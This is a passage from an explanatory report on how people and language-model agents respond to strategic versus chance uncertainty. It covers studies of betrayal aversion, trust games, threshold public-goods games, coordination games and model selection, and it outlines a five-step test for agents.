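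Participants also forecast how many of ten others would choose each action. The researchers could then compare a person's certainty equivalent for a game with the same person's certainty equivalent for a lottery at the probability the person had forecast. They described the value of an option as

W = (π + α) × u(x₁) + (1 − π − α) × u(x₂) − δ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the higher and lower payoffs, π is the stated probability of the higher one, and u is the person's utility function, estimated from the lotteries with known probabilities. A positive α means optimism about the outcome, and a positive δ means a general dislike of the source of uncertainty. Each person valued both actions, which gives two equations for the two unknowns.

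The median person was pessimistic in the stag hunt (α = −0.065) and optimistic in the market-entry game (α = 0.214). If a risk-neutral person forecasts a 70% chance of €25 and a 30% chance of €5, the option is worth €19.00 on average, but the median pessimism in the stag hunt would lower its value to €17.70. Bruttel and colleagues found no general preference for or against strategic uncertainty itself in either game. A test with only one game could therefore mistake an agent's reaction to that game for its attitude to other agents.

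The method has two weaknesses. First, the researchers excluded 102 of the 228 participants from their main analysis for inconsistent answers, such as asking less for their preferred action than for the other one. When they included everyone, the median participant was still pessimistic in one game and optimistic in the other. Second, the formula adds α to π, so the method cannot distinguish a person who misreports a forecast from one who is optimistic or pessimistic.

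### Betrayal aversion

People may also dislike losing to a person more than losing to chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested this with 145 people. A decision maker could take a sure $10 or accept a gamble that paid $15 or $8. The researchers asked for the lowest probability of winning $15 at which the decision maker would gamble, rather than for a certainty equivalent. For someone who cares only about average payoff, that probability is 2/7, or about 0.29.

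| Who or what decides | Effect on a second person | Mean probability required |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | None | 0.37 |
| Chance | Receives $15 if the decision maker wins, $22 if not | 0.32 |
| The second person | Receives $15 for rewarding trust, $22 for betraying it | 0.54 |

The middle row controls for concern about the second person's payoffs. Those payoffs are the same as in the trust game, so concern about them can't explain why the required probability rose from 0.32 to 0.54. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed the rise to *betrayal aversion*, an extra dislike of losing because someone broke one's trust. A risk-neutral person who requires 0.54 is acting as if the $8 outcome were worth only about $4. The researchers also considered other explanations, including a dislike of giving up control. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found in *Betrayal Aversion* (2008) that people in six countries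 were less willing to take risks when another person, rather than chance, decided the outcome.

In *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) argue that unknown probabilities could produce the same pattern. The original analysis assumed that people's guesses about how many partners were trustworthy would not affect the probability they required. This assumption holds for people who maximise expected utility, but many people don't.

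Their own experiment with 248 students measured attitudes to unknown probabilities directly. Each student considered three possible events and reported the known chance of winning €15 that seemed as good as a bet on each event, and on each pair of events. If s is the average answer for single events and c the average for pairs, the two measures are

b = 1 − (s + c) and a = 1 − 3 × (c − s).

Someone who treats unknown probabilities like known ones has s = 1/3 and c = 2/3, so a and b are both zero. A positive b means that the person is averse to unknown probabilities. A positive a means that the person responds too little to differences in likelihood, as if every event were closer to fifty-fifty.

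| Subject of the bet | Mean aversion (b) | Mean insensitivity (a) |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden mark on a card | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| A partner's choice of snack | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| A partner's choice in a trust game | −0.05 | 0.28 |

The students were no more averse to betting on a partner's trustworthiness than on a partner's taste in snacks, and they were less averse to either than to betting on the card. But they were less sensitive to likelihoods in the trust game. Someone with this lower sensitivity would rather bet on a partner than on chance when success is unlikely, and would rather bet on chance when success is likely. A test at a single probability could therefore find either preference.

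This evidence weakens the case for betrayal aversion but doesn't rule it out. Some of the students' bets paid out when the partner was selfish, so the measures could miss a dislike of losing money to a selfish partner. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, by Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, compared human partners with a machine that made the same choices with the same probabilities. Participants trusted the humans less, even after the researchers controlled for beliefs and for attitudes to unknown probabilities. *What you don't know won't hurt you* varied how participants' uncertainty about a partner was resolved, and its results also support betrayal aversion.

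### Tests of language models

Four studies of language models each contain part of a source-matched test, but none replaces the other player with a chance process that has the same payoffs and probabilities.

The closest study, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), concerns joint decisions under risk. In it, 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, looked for food at one of nine locations. Locations with more food carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. The agents had to learn this over 120 rounds alone. They then played 60 rounds in pairs, each forecasting its partner's choice before making its own. The pair went to the midpoint of the two choices and split doubled rewards and losses equally.

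Cautious and bold agents moved towards each other when paired, as 764 people had done in the same task. But people adjusted about five times as strongly as the agents to their distance from their partner. People also responded when their partner had just moved towards them, while the agents showed no detectable response to such moves.

Having agents learn the risk alone first is useful because it separates knowledge of the environment from knowledge of the partner. But the second phase adds a partner to the risk instead of replacing one source of uncertainty with the other, and it gives each agent a reason to care about someone else's payoff. A better control would be a random device that shifts the pair's location as often and as far as a real partner does. This control would also show how much of the movement was regression to the mean, since the researchers classified agents as cautious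 or bold by their earlier choices.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured how trustworthy models expect strangers to be. In the standard trust game, a sender gives some money to a receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Each of 20 models saw five past transactions and forecast the share that a new receiver would return. They used the forecast to generate five new transactions, showed these to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. The influence of the starting examples fades over these rounds, so the forecasts come to reflect the model's own prior expectation.

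GPT-4.1's expectations were closest to the behaviour of real people, who return 37% on average, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected people to return less. The study can't show whether a model expects something different of people than of a random process, because it didn't include a matched version with a random process. That version would be easy to run, since researchers had already used the same procedure to find models' expectations about coins. The prompt also told the model to imagine being a behavioural economist, which could have encouraged it to recall published averages.

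In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) changed the opponent and kept the game the same. Models played ten rounds as the sender against programs that each returned a fixed share of what they received: 0%, 50% or 100%. The table gives the models' earnings as a share of the most they could have earned.

| Model and instruction | Returns 0% | Returns 50% | Returns 100% |
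|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| o1-mini, maximise profit | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| o3-mini, maximise profit | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0% | 100% | 100% |

o1-mini's results match a policy of sending nothing to anyone, which earns exactly 100%, 67% and 33%. In one transcript, it described the ten-round game as "one-shot" and gave the textbook argument for sending nothing. It may have recalled a familiar answer instead of thinking about its opponent. It also had no chance to correct itself, since a sender who sends nothing never sees what the receiver would return. When instructed to seek risk, o3-mini sent everything, even to the program that returned nothing. These models are old, but newer ones could show the same pattern.

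Wording also had the largest effect in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Telling a model to act selfishly or unselfishly changed its choices more than switching to another model or another version of the trust game did. The models' reactions to the other player's moves were mostly unstable. However, each model played against itself, with as many as 30 games in one query, so it faced little real uncertainty about a separate agent.

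### A test in five steps

A full test can combine these parts. The tester should start a new conversation for each answer, so earlier answers don't influence later ones. With 400 answers per version, a 10-percentage-point difference in how often the agent takes the uncertain option is nearly three times the standard error.

#### Step 1: Match a game with a lottery

The tester prepares 100 partner programs, 70 of which hunt the stag, and tells the agent these numbers. The agent chooses between a sure amount and a stag hunt with a program drawn at random. In the lottery version, it chooses between the same sure amount and a ticket from a box in which 70 of 100 tickets win. In a third version, a ticket again decides the outcome, but a passive second player receives what the partner would have received. The tester varies the sure amount to find the agent's certainty equivalent in each version.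 The partner programs must not see or respond to the sure amount.

If the agent's instructions tell it to maximise its average payoff, a clear difference between its certainty equivalents for the game and the lottery indicates a failure. The passive version helps to rule out social preferences as the cause. If the agent's certainty equivalent for the passive version matches the one for the game, concern about the other player's payoff could explain the whole difference between the game and the lottery. The tester should repeat the comparison with 20 and 50 winners, and with a market-entry game, because the direction of the difference can depend on both the probability and the game.

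#### Step 2: Ask for a forecast

Next, the tester withholds the number of stag hunters and winning tickets. The agent sees 20 past results, in the same order for the partners and the tickets, and forecasts the next result for each. The tester then offers it a lottery whose chance of winning equals the probability it gave that the partner would hunt stag.

The agent fails if its choices don't follow its forecasts. For example, it might forecast a 70% chance that its partner will hunt the stag, and prefer a ticket with a 70% chance of winning to a sure 6, yet take the sure 6 instead of hunting. The agent doesn't fail merely because it makes different forecasts for programs and tickets after seeing the same 20 results, since it can reasonably have different prior beliefs about them.

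A bad forecast may also come from inaccurate reporting, since Sobotka and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs can be less accurate than the information inside the network. The tester should therefore score forecasts against the true probabilities, as in the hide-and-seek experiments. The tester should also leave out the forecast question in half the trials to see whether asking it changes the agent's choice.

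#### Step 3: Change the opponent and keep the environment

This step can use the shared task that needs both a working machine and a helpful partner. The agent sees separate records in which the machine worked in 16 of 20 trials and the partner helped in 15 of 20. It then gets a new partner that helped in 19 of 20. The table shows the forecasts that follow from these frequencies if the machine and the partner are independent.

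| Situation | Machine works | Partner helps | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine and partner | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Original machine, new partner | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| New machine, original partner | 95% | 75% | about 71% |

An agent fails if, with the new partner, its forecast for the task stays at 60% or its forecast for the machine changes. The main alternative explanation for a failure is that the agent lacked evidence. An agent that knows nothing about a new partner may sensibly expect it to resemble the old one, and an agent that never risks relying on its partner can't learn about it. Showing the agent the partner's record removes both problems.

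#### Step 4: Change the environment and keep the opponent

The tester now restores the original partner and supplies a new machine that worked in 19 of 20 trials. The agent fails if it changes its forecast of the partner's behavior. However, a partner might help more often when a better machine makes the effort worthwhile. To rule out this explanation, the tester should tell the agent that the partner decides without knowing which machine is in use.

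Changing the partner's payoffs tests the opposite case, where the forecast should change. Suppose Ann knows that Bob is a program that maximises its own payoff, and the tester raises the value of Bob's hare from 6 to 11. Ann's payoffs stay the same, but Bob will now always take the hare, so her forecast that he hunts the stag should fall almost to zero. In the matching lottery, a bystander receives 11 instead of 6 when the ticket loses, and the forecast should not change.

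An agent whose forecast stays the same in the game is treating Bob as a lottery, and one whose forecast changes in the lottery is treating a random draw as if it had motives. Social preferences are unlikely to explain either result, because this step compares forecasts rather than choices. A model could still have memorised how the stag hunt works, so the tester should also use games with unfamiliar payoffs and no recognisable name.

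#### Step 5: Reword the prompts

Finally, the tester repeats the earlier steps with different wording. Some versions should swap the labels and order of the actions, replace "partner" with "the other program", or tell another story with the same payoffs. The agent fails if the difference between the game and the lottery disappears or reverses from one wording to another. Doing well only on the well-known version of a game suggests memorisation. As in tests of reasoning depth, the tester must use games in which different beliefs lead to different actions.

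Every new wording has to appear in both the game and the lottery, because it may change how much risk the agent accepts from any source. In the experiment by Okada and colleagues, a description of the agent's attitude to risk moved its average location from 3.1 to 7.2 on the nine-point scale before it had met any partner.

The tester should also compare how each combination of model and prompt values the game and the lottery before averaging across combinations. Houser et al. (2010) warn that trust and risk tasks can produce the same overall distribution of choices even when individuals' choices in the two are unrelated. If a model values the game 2 points above the lottery under one prompt and 2 points below it under another, the average difference is zero, although the model failed both times.

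## How language-model agents behave in mixed populations

A tester can choose an agent's partners, but a deployed agent will interact with other companies' models, other versions of itself and people. Developers often test agents in self-play, where an agent plays with copies of itself, but a good score there doesn't show how the agent would treat other partners. An agent that adapts to its partners and one that follows a fixed rule can behave identically in self-play, because the copies may never do anything that would make the adaptive agent change its behavior.

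### A known risk and unknown partners

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in 3,950 games with production models from five providers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what everyone paid. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all of it with probability p.

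The risk p creates environmental uncertainty, and the other players' payments create strategic uncertainty. The researchers could change either one without changing the other.

The fair share, an equal split of the target, is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes it, each player keeps 20 units for certain, while if no one contributes, each expects to keep 40 × (1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if p is above 0.5. Even then, contributing nothing is an equilibrium because no player can reach the target alone, so whether a player facing a high risk should contribute depends on what it expects the others to do. No expectation about the others can justify contributing when p is zero, or when the pool has already reached the target or can no longer reach it.

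### The response to risk

Huynh and colleagues ran each model in self-play at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The table shows the average payment per player at zero risk, and two results averaged over all eleven levels.

| Model | Units paid at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
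| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the models paid about the fair share at every positive risk level, and Grok paid far more. All the models except Luna also paid at zero risk, when there was no loss to prevent. By contrast, human groups in the original experiment with these rules reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

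Success rates don't measure how much the models wasted. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok kept paying after the pool was full. The best possible policy would have earned 25.5 on average. A group that never paid anything would have earned 20, as much as Gemini and more than any of the other models. Qwen's groups failed because their players paid 2 units a round for nine rounds, then almost all paid nothing in the last one.

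A strong fear of ending up with nothing could explain why a player pays the fair share at a risk of only 10%, but not why it pays at zero risk. The prompt may explain that, because it said the group "must" reach the target and never said what the player wanted. When the researchers replaced the moral wording with neutral wording, most models still paid at zero risk. When they also told each player that only its own final cash mattered, the average payment at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini. Even with this instruction, only Luna went from paying little at 10% risk (7.7 units) to paying the fair share at 90% (20.1).

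In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether a player would earn more on average by paying the fair share and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and Luna usually gave the right answer and changed it as the risk changed, but their payments in the game stayed the same. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between what models could infer about an opponent and how they played.

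### The response to partners

The researchers then grouped one model with five scripted partners that always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average. The model saw every payment but was not told that its partners followed scripts. If the partners always pay 0 or always pay 4, the best response is to pay nothing, because the model's payments can't change the outcome. With the other two types, the best response is to pay nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly the fair share when it is above.

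No model consistently found the best response. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in each of those the best response was the fair share that they tended to pay anyway. Some early payments are reasonable because the partners' behavior is unknown at the start, but payments after the outcome is settled are harder to defend. With partners who never paid, Qwen wasted 12.1 units per game after the target had become unreachable, and Grok wasted 11.1. The other three models wasted at most 0.2.

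The models did react to their partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments across the three fixed-amount scripts, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. For a player who always gave the best response, risk would have explained half of the variation. Luna came close to the best response with generous partners, paying only 4.5 units in total when the others always paid 4. Qwen moved in the wrong direction, paying more than usual when its partners paid nothing. In this game, most of the models were more sensitive to strategic conditions than to environmental ones, but they didn't respond well to what they observed.

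### One unlike partner

Groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Before the last round, a mixed group often needs exactly one more fair share from each player. In that position, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time. If five players contribute 20 units each over the game and the sixth contributes 18, the total is 118, which is 2 units short of the target, and all six may lose everything.

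Groups of Claude or Grok players were more robust than groups of more exact players because they usually paid more than they had to, which could make up for Qwen's missing payment. One Grok player also helped five Qwen players succeed in most games, because Grok typically paid more than the 30 units left to cover when each Qwen player paid 18. Other models free-rode on Grok's overpayment. Luna, for example, paid only 10.5 units in a group with five Grok players, about half its usual amount.

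A developer who saw only self-play would have ranked Gemini's precision above Claude's slight overpayment, because the extra payment has no value when every partner is a copy of the same model. It becomes useful when a partner may not pay its share.

### How population size changes which model spreads

Companies tend to keep the agents that earn more and drop the others. Huynh and colleagues simulated this with the payoffs they had measured, by having agents tend to adopt the model of a higher earner. This favoured Qwen, the model that paid least relative to its groupmates, when the whole population was a single group of six. It favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90% when 30 agents met in random groups of six.

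Everyone in a group faces the same pool and the same catastrophe, so whoever pays less earns more on average than the rest of that group, even if the group fails. Suppose one agent who pays 18 joins a population of agents who pay 20, and any group with the low payer in it misses the target. A group that misses the target has a 90% chance of losing all its remaining money. The low payer then expects 10% of the 22 it has left, or 2.2. The others expect 2 if they are grouped with the low payer and 20 if they are not.

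| Population | Average payoff of the agents who pay 20 | Payoff of the agent who pays 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 16.9 | 2.2 |

In a population of six, the others always play with the low payer, so it earns more than they do. With even one more agent, the others sometimes play without it, and their average payoff exceeds its own. Huynh and colleagues likewise found that the favoured model changed at seven or eight agents. At a risk of 10%, missing the target costs little, and the same calculation for a population of 30 gives the low payer a slightly higher average, 19.8 against 19.7. Qwen also won at low risk in the simulation, in both population sizes.

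In the small population, selection favoured models that did worse as a group. At a risk of 90%, these models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. A company that ranks agents by their scores within shared games could therefore choose the one that does the most damage. The winners changed when selection was weaker or when the researchers removed one candidate, so the particular ranking matters less than the effect of population size.

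### When agents give the same answer

Huynh and colleagues' game rewards a group whose payments add up to the right total. Other games reward agents for making the same choice, or for making different ones. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of game with 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. Each subject answered 12 open questions, which asked for things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One version asked only for a valid answer. A second rewarded subjects for matching another subject's answer, and a third rewarded them for giving a different one.

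The researchers measured the agreement rate, which is the chance that two subjects give the same answer. If the subjects give answer r with probabilities P(r) and Q(r), it is

A = Σ P(r) × Q(r),

summed over all answers. A pair's success rate is A when matching pays and 1 − A when differing pays.

| Pair | No reward for either | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
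| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the first column *primary* algorithmic monoculture, because it appears when agents have no reason to coordinate. *Strategic* monoculture is the adjustment that agents make when the rewards change. The models made such adjustments. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers to the number question when matching earned no reward, and 78.8% when it did.

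The models were better than people at choosing the same answer and worse at choosing different ones. They agreed 27% of the time, as often as two agents would if each picked at random from fewer than four answers. People agreed about as often as if they were picking from 25. When the goal is to differ, two copies of a model may both avoid the obvious city and then choose the same obscure one. If the model is deterministic and both copies receive the same prompt, they always give the same answer, so they succeed whenever the goal is to match and fail whenever it is to differ.

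Mixing the models lowered agreement in every version of the game, which hurt them when the game rewarded matching answers and helped them when it rewarded different ones. A self-play test can therefore overstate how well an agent will coordinate with unfamiliar agents on one answer, and understate how well it will choose differently from them. Games that reward different choices are common in the economy. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If both agents concentrate on CVs, or both on cover letters, they make the same mistakes, and 69% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If the agents concentrate on different documents, the share is 73%.

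The models have trouble differing even though they can produce enough possible answers. When the researchers had 14 of the models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but it made the models worse at matching. Even at the highest temperatures, the models were still worse than people at differing and better at matching.

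Ballestero and colleagues also varied what the prompt said about the other player, which changed the models' written reasoning but hardly changed their results. Models told that they faced an identical copy wrote more about randomising when the game rewarded different answers, and more about uniquely natural answers when it rewarded matching ones. Agreement between copies rose by only 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by only 2.0 when differing was rewarded. Telling a model that it faced another person changed agreement by about one point in both versions. A game theorist would expect a much larger effect from describing the other player as a copy, because a copy, unlike a stranger, is likely to repeat the model's own reasoning. A designer who relies on an agent's written reasoning could easily overestimate how much its choices depend on its partner.

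### People's guesses against language models

People in mixed games act on their beliefs about AI agents. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The students' mean guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said a language model could reason its way to that answer. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 and splitting the prize.

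Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had actually guessed 50, the average guess of a level-0 player. The students' mistake didn't hurt their results, because any guess from 0 to 49 wins against two guesses of 50. Two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. A student who guessed 0 for the wrong reason would still have won, and could learn the models' guesses only at the end of the experiment.

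The gap between 29 and 23 may partly reflect practice, because every student played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was also the first task of the session. Without that session, the gap shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in guesses of 0 is somewhat more robust, at 5.6% against people and 16.7% against models.

### Conversation with an AI partner

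In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people talk to their partner. The 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and after each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. Most participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2, which started each game with no memory of earlier ones.

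| Partner and conversation | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no conversation | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | about 8 points less than with GPT-5.2 |

Conversations after the first added almost nothing, probably because GPT-5.2 was predictable. In every condition, it opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more, rarely defected first, and mostly played like tit-for-tat. Talking therefore changed people's expectations more than it changed the AI's behavior.

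In games without chat, people were warier than they needed to be. A game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose the partner either always defects or cooperates until someone defects. A participant who also cooperates until betrayed expects 150 points with the cooperative partner and 68 with the constant defector, while a participant who always defects expects 105 and 85. Cooperating is therefore better if the chance of a cooperative partner is above about 27%. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98% of these games, but only 50% to 65% of people did. The rest either expected GPT-5.2 to cooperate much less often or hoped to exploit it.

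Participants also treated human and AI partners differently under the same chat rules. With chat before every round, the most common strategy towards another person was tit-for-tat, used by an estimated 40%, while apparently nobody used it with the AI. The most common strategy towards the AI was unconditional cooperation, also at an estimated 40%, compared with 15% towards a person. These estimates are less reliable than they look, because conditional and unconditional cooperation look the same when the partner never defects. Participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection.

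The 8-point advantage for the AI was barely significant overall and had faded by the last three games, so the safer conclusion is that people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with each other. The two conditions with AI chat took place in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so the measured effects of conversation and partner could both include a difference between student populations. Anwar and Georgalos consider this unlikely, and a rise from 49% to 84% would be a lot to attribute to differences between two similar groups of students.

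### Can models replace the people?

Developers may want to replace human participants with language models because experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared nine open models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a large network. The best-fitting model, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. On a regular grid of 625 players, it cooperated 29% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people.

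The simulated players were much more alike than the human players. The standard deviation of their cooperation rates was 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people, and they responded differently to what their neighbours had done. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones who chose at random improved some measures, but the decision rules still didn't match people's. An agent trained or tested on such a population would rarely meet the very generous or very selfish people who are common in a real one.

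### Differences between providers and versions

Language models differ widely in how readily they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models performed similarly in coordination games and in games that reward several steps of reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows three of the models, and its last column refers to ten-round games whose length the models knew.

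| Model | Overall cooperation | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro would look alike to a cooperative partner for most of a game. In the last round, when players can no longer retaliate, Gemini always defected and Claude usually didn't. A partner that had concluded from the first nine rounds that both models were cooperators would be wrong about Gemini.

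Affonso concludes that a model's provider predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. However, the 16 cheaper models played each other as well as scripted opponents, while nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, and only once in each combination. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more against more cooperative opponents, so rates from the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Rates still differ widely within each group. Among the frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Among the cheaper ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%.

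A model's provider is still a poor predictor of whether it will cooperate, because cooperation changed so much between versions. In OpenAI's Mini series, it fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 and 6.3% with GPT-5. In Google's Flash series, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. An agent should therefore treat the behavior of a company's earlier model as weak evidence of how its new one will behave. The setting matters as well, since GPT-5.2 cooperated reliably in Anwar and Georgalos's open-ended games with people.

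### Choosing a model to suit the opponent

If models differ this much, a company could choose a different model for each game. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with ten open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, in five games. No model was best in all five. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored highest in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but was among the worst in chicken. Also in chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the smaller and larger versions never did.

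The researchers compared a selector that was told who its opponent was with several that had to learn from results. The best learner used Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over how well each model does, draws one sample from each distribution, and picks the model with the highest sample. Both selectors weighed payoffs against the cost of running the model, but the table gives only the payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

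| Game | Selector that knows the opponent | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 88.9 | 87.4 |
| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops between battlefields) | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| Cournot duopoly (choosing how much to produce) | 43.0 | 39.4 |
| Stag hunt | 88.1 | 78.0 |
| Vickrey auction (the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid) | 75.1 | 73.4 |

Knowing the opponent helped most in the stag hunt. The advantage was larger when the score included running costs, and in the duopoly the score was 80.7 with that knowledge and 47.7 without it. But the researchers worked out the informed selector's choices after the matches, so its results are an upper limit. Selecting models without knowing the opponent gave no advantage. Thompson sampling did not beat the best single model even in the duopoly, where it had its largest lead over the other learners. Versions of it designed for changing opponents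 did worse than the standard version when the opponent was also switching models. A company that doesn't know which opponents its agent will face would do better to pick one good all-round model than to rely on these selectors.

### Prompts, small models and short games

These results may apply only to particular prompts and weak models in artificial games. Prompts can have large effects. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025), groups of eight agents on small, older models decided whether to pay for benefits to their neighbours. The cooperation rate was 65% with a neutral prompt, 93% with a prompt to maximise society's wealth, and 89% with a prompt for each agent to maximise its own wealth. Agents could drop uncooperative neighbours, so cooperating may have been profitable, but the models may equally have misjudged their interests.

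The prompt can explain only part of the behavior that Huynh and colleagues observed. In their controls, two rewordings hardly changed the average payments of four of the five models. A clear statement of the goal, which a sensible developer would include, stopped Claude and Gemini from paying at zero risk, but they still did not respond differently to a 10% risk and a 90% one. The researchers tested the statement only in self-play, so it might still improve how the models respond to partners unlike themselves.

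Reliance on small models weakens some findings more than others. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), a high-school project, compared five small open models with published data on people. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. One model cooperated every time in both conditions, and another cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. Such models are a poor guide to stronger ones, and the project ran only 100 rounds per model and condition.

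Huynh and colleagues also used cheaper models, because they expected companies to choose these for running many agents at once. The most wasteful behaviour was paying heavily after the outcome was settled, and it came from versions of Qwen and Grok that don't reason before answering. The prompt didn't show the running total either, so some of the waste may have come from bad arithmetic. More reasoning would probably reduce it. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, several reasoning models were much better than average at differing from their copies, with agreement rates of 11% to 14%, compared with 4% for people. Those models date from 2025, and current ones may do as well as people.

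Short games leave agents little time to learn. Two copies of a model that chose the same city could choose different ones in the next round, but Ballestero and colleagues' subjects never saw a result. Knowing which round is last also explains part of the trouble in mixed groups, since Qwen's missing payment depended on the round number and not on the state of the pool. An open-ended game would remove that cue. But many real dealings have a last round, and some, such as the sale of a second-hand bicycle, may have only one round.

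### Agents from different companies

Most evidence about encounters between different companies' agents still comes from experiments like these. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an article by researchers at the software company Salesforce, opens with a scene set in the near future, in which an assistant contacts three car dealerships' sales agents to find a sedan for under $35,000. Loupia reports that, before letting its own agents bargain for users, Anthropic has consulted law firms about how to represent a client without crushing the other side.

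The Agent2Agent Protocol, an open standard, already lets agents from different vendors find each other, delegate tasks and exchange results. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), 5 of 22 AI firms use it. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working together on such protocols. A shared protocol lets a buyer's agent understand an offer from a seller's agent. To predict whether the seller's agent will honor the offer, the buyer's agent would also need to know the other agent's model, version and instructions, or have a record of its past dealings.
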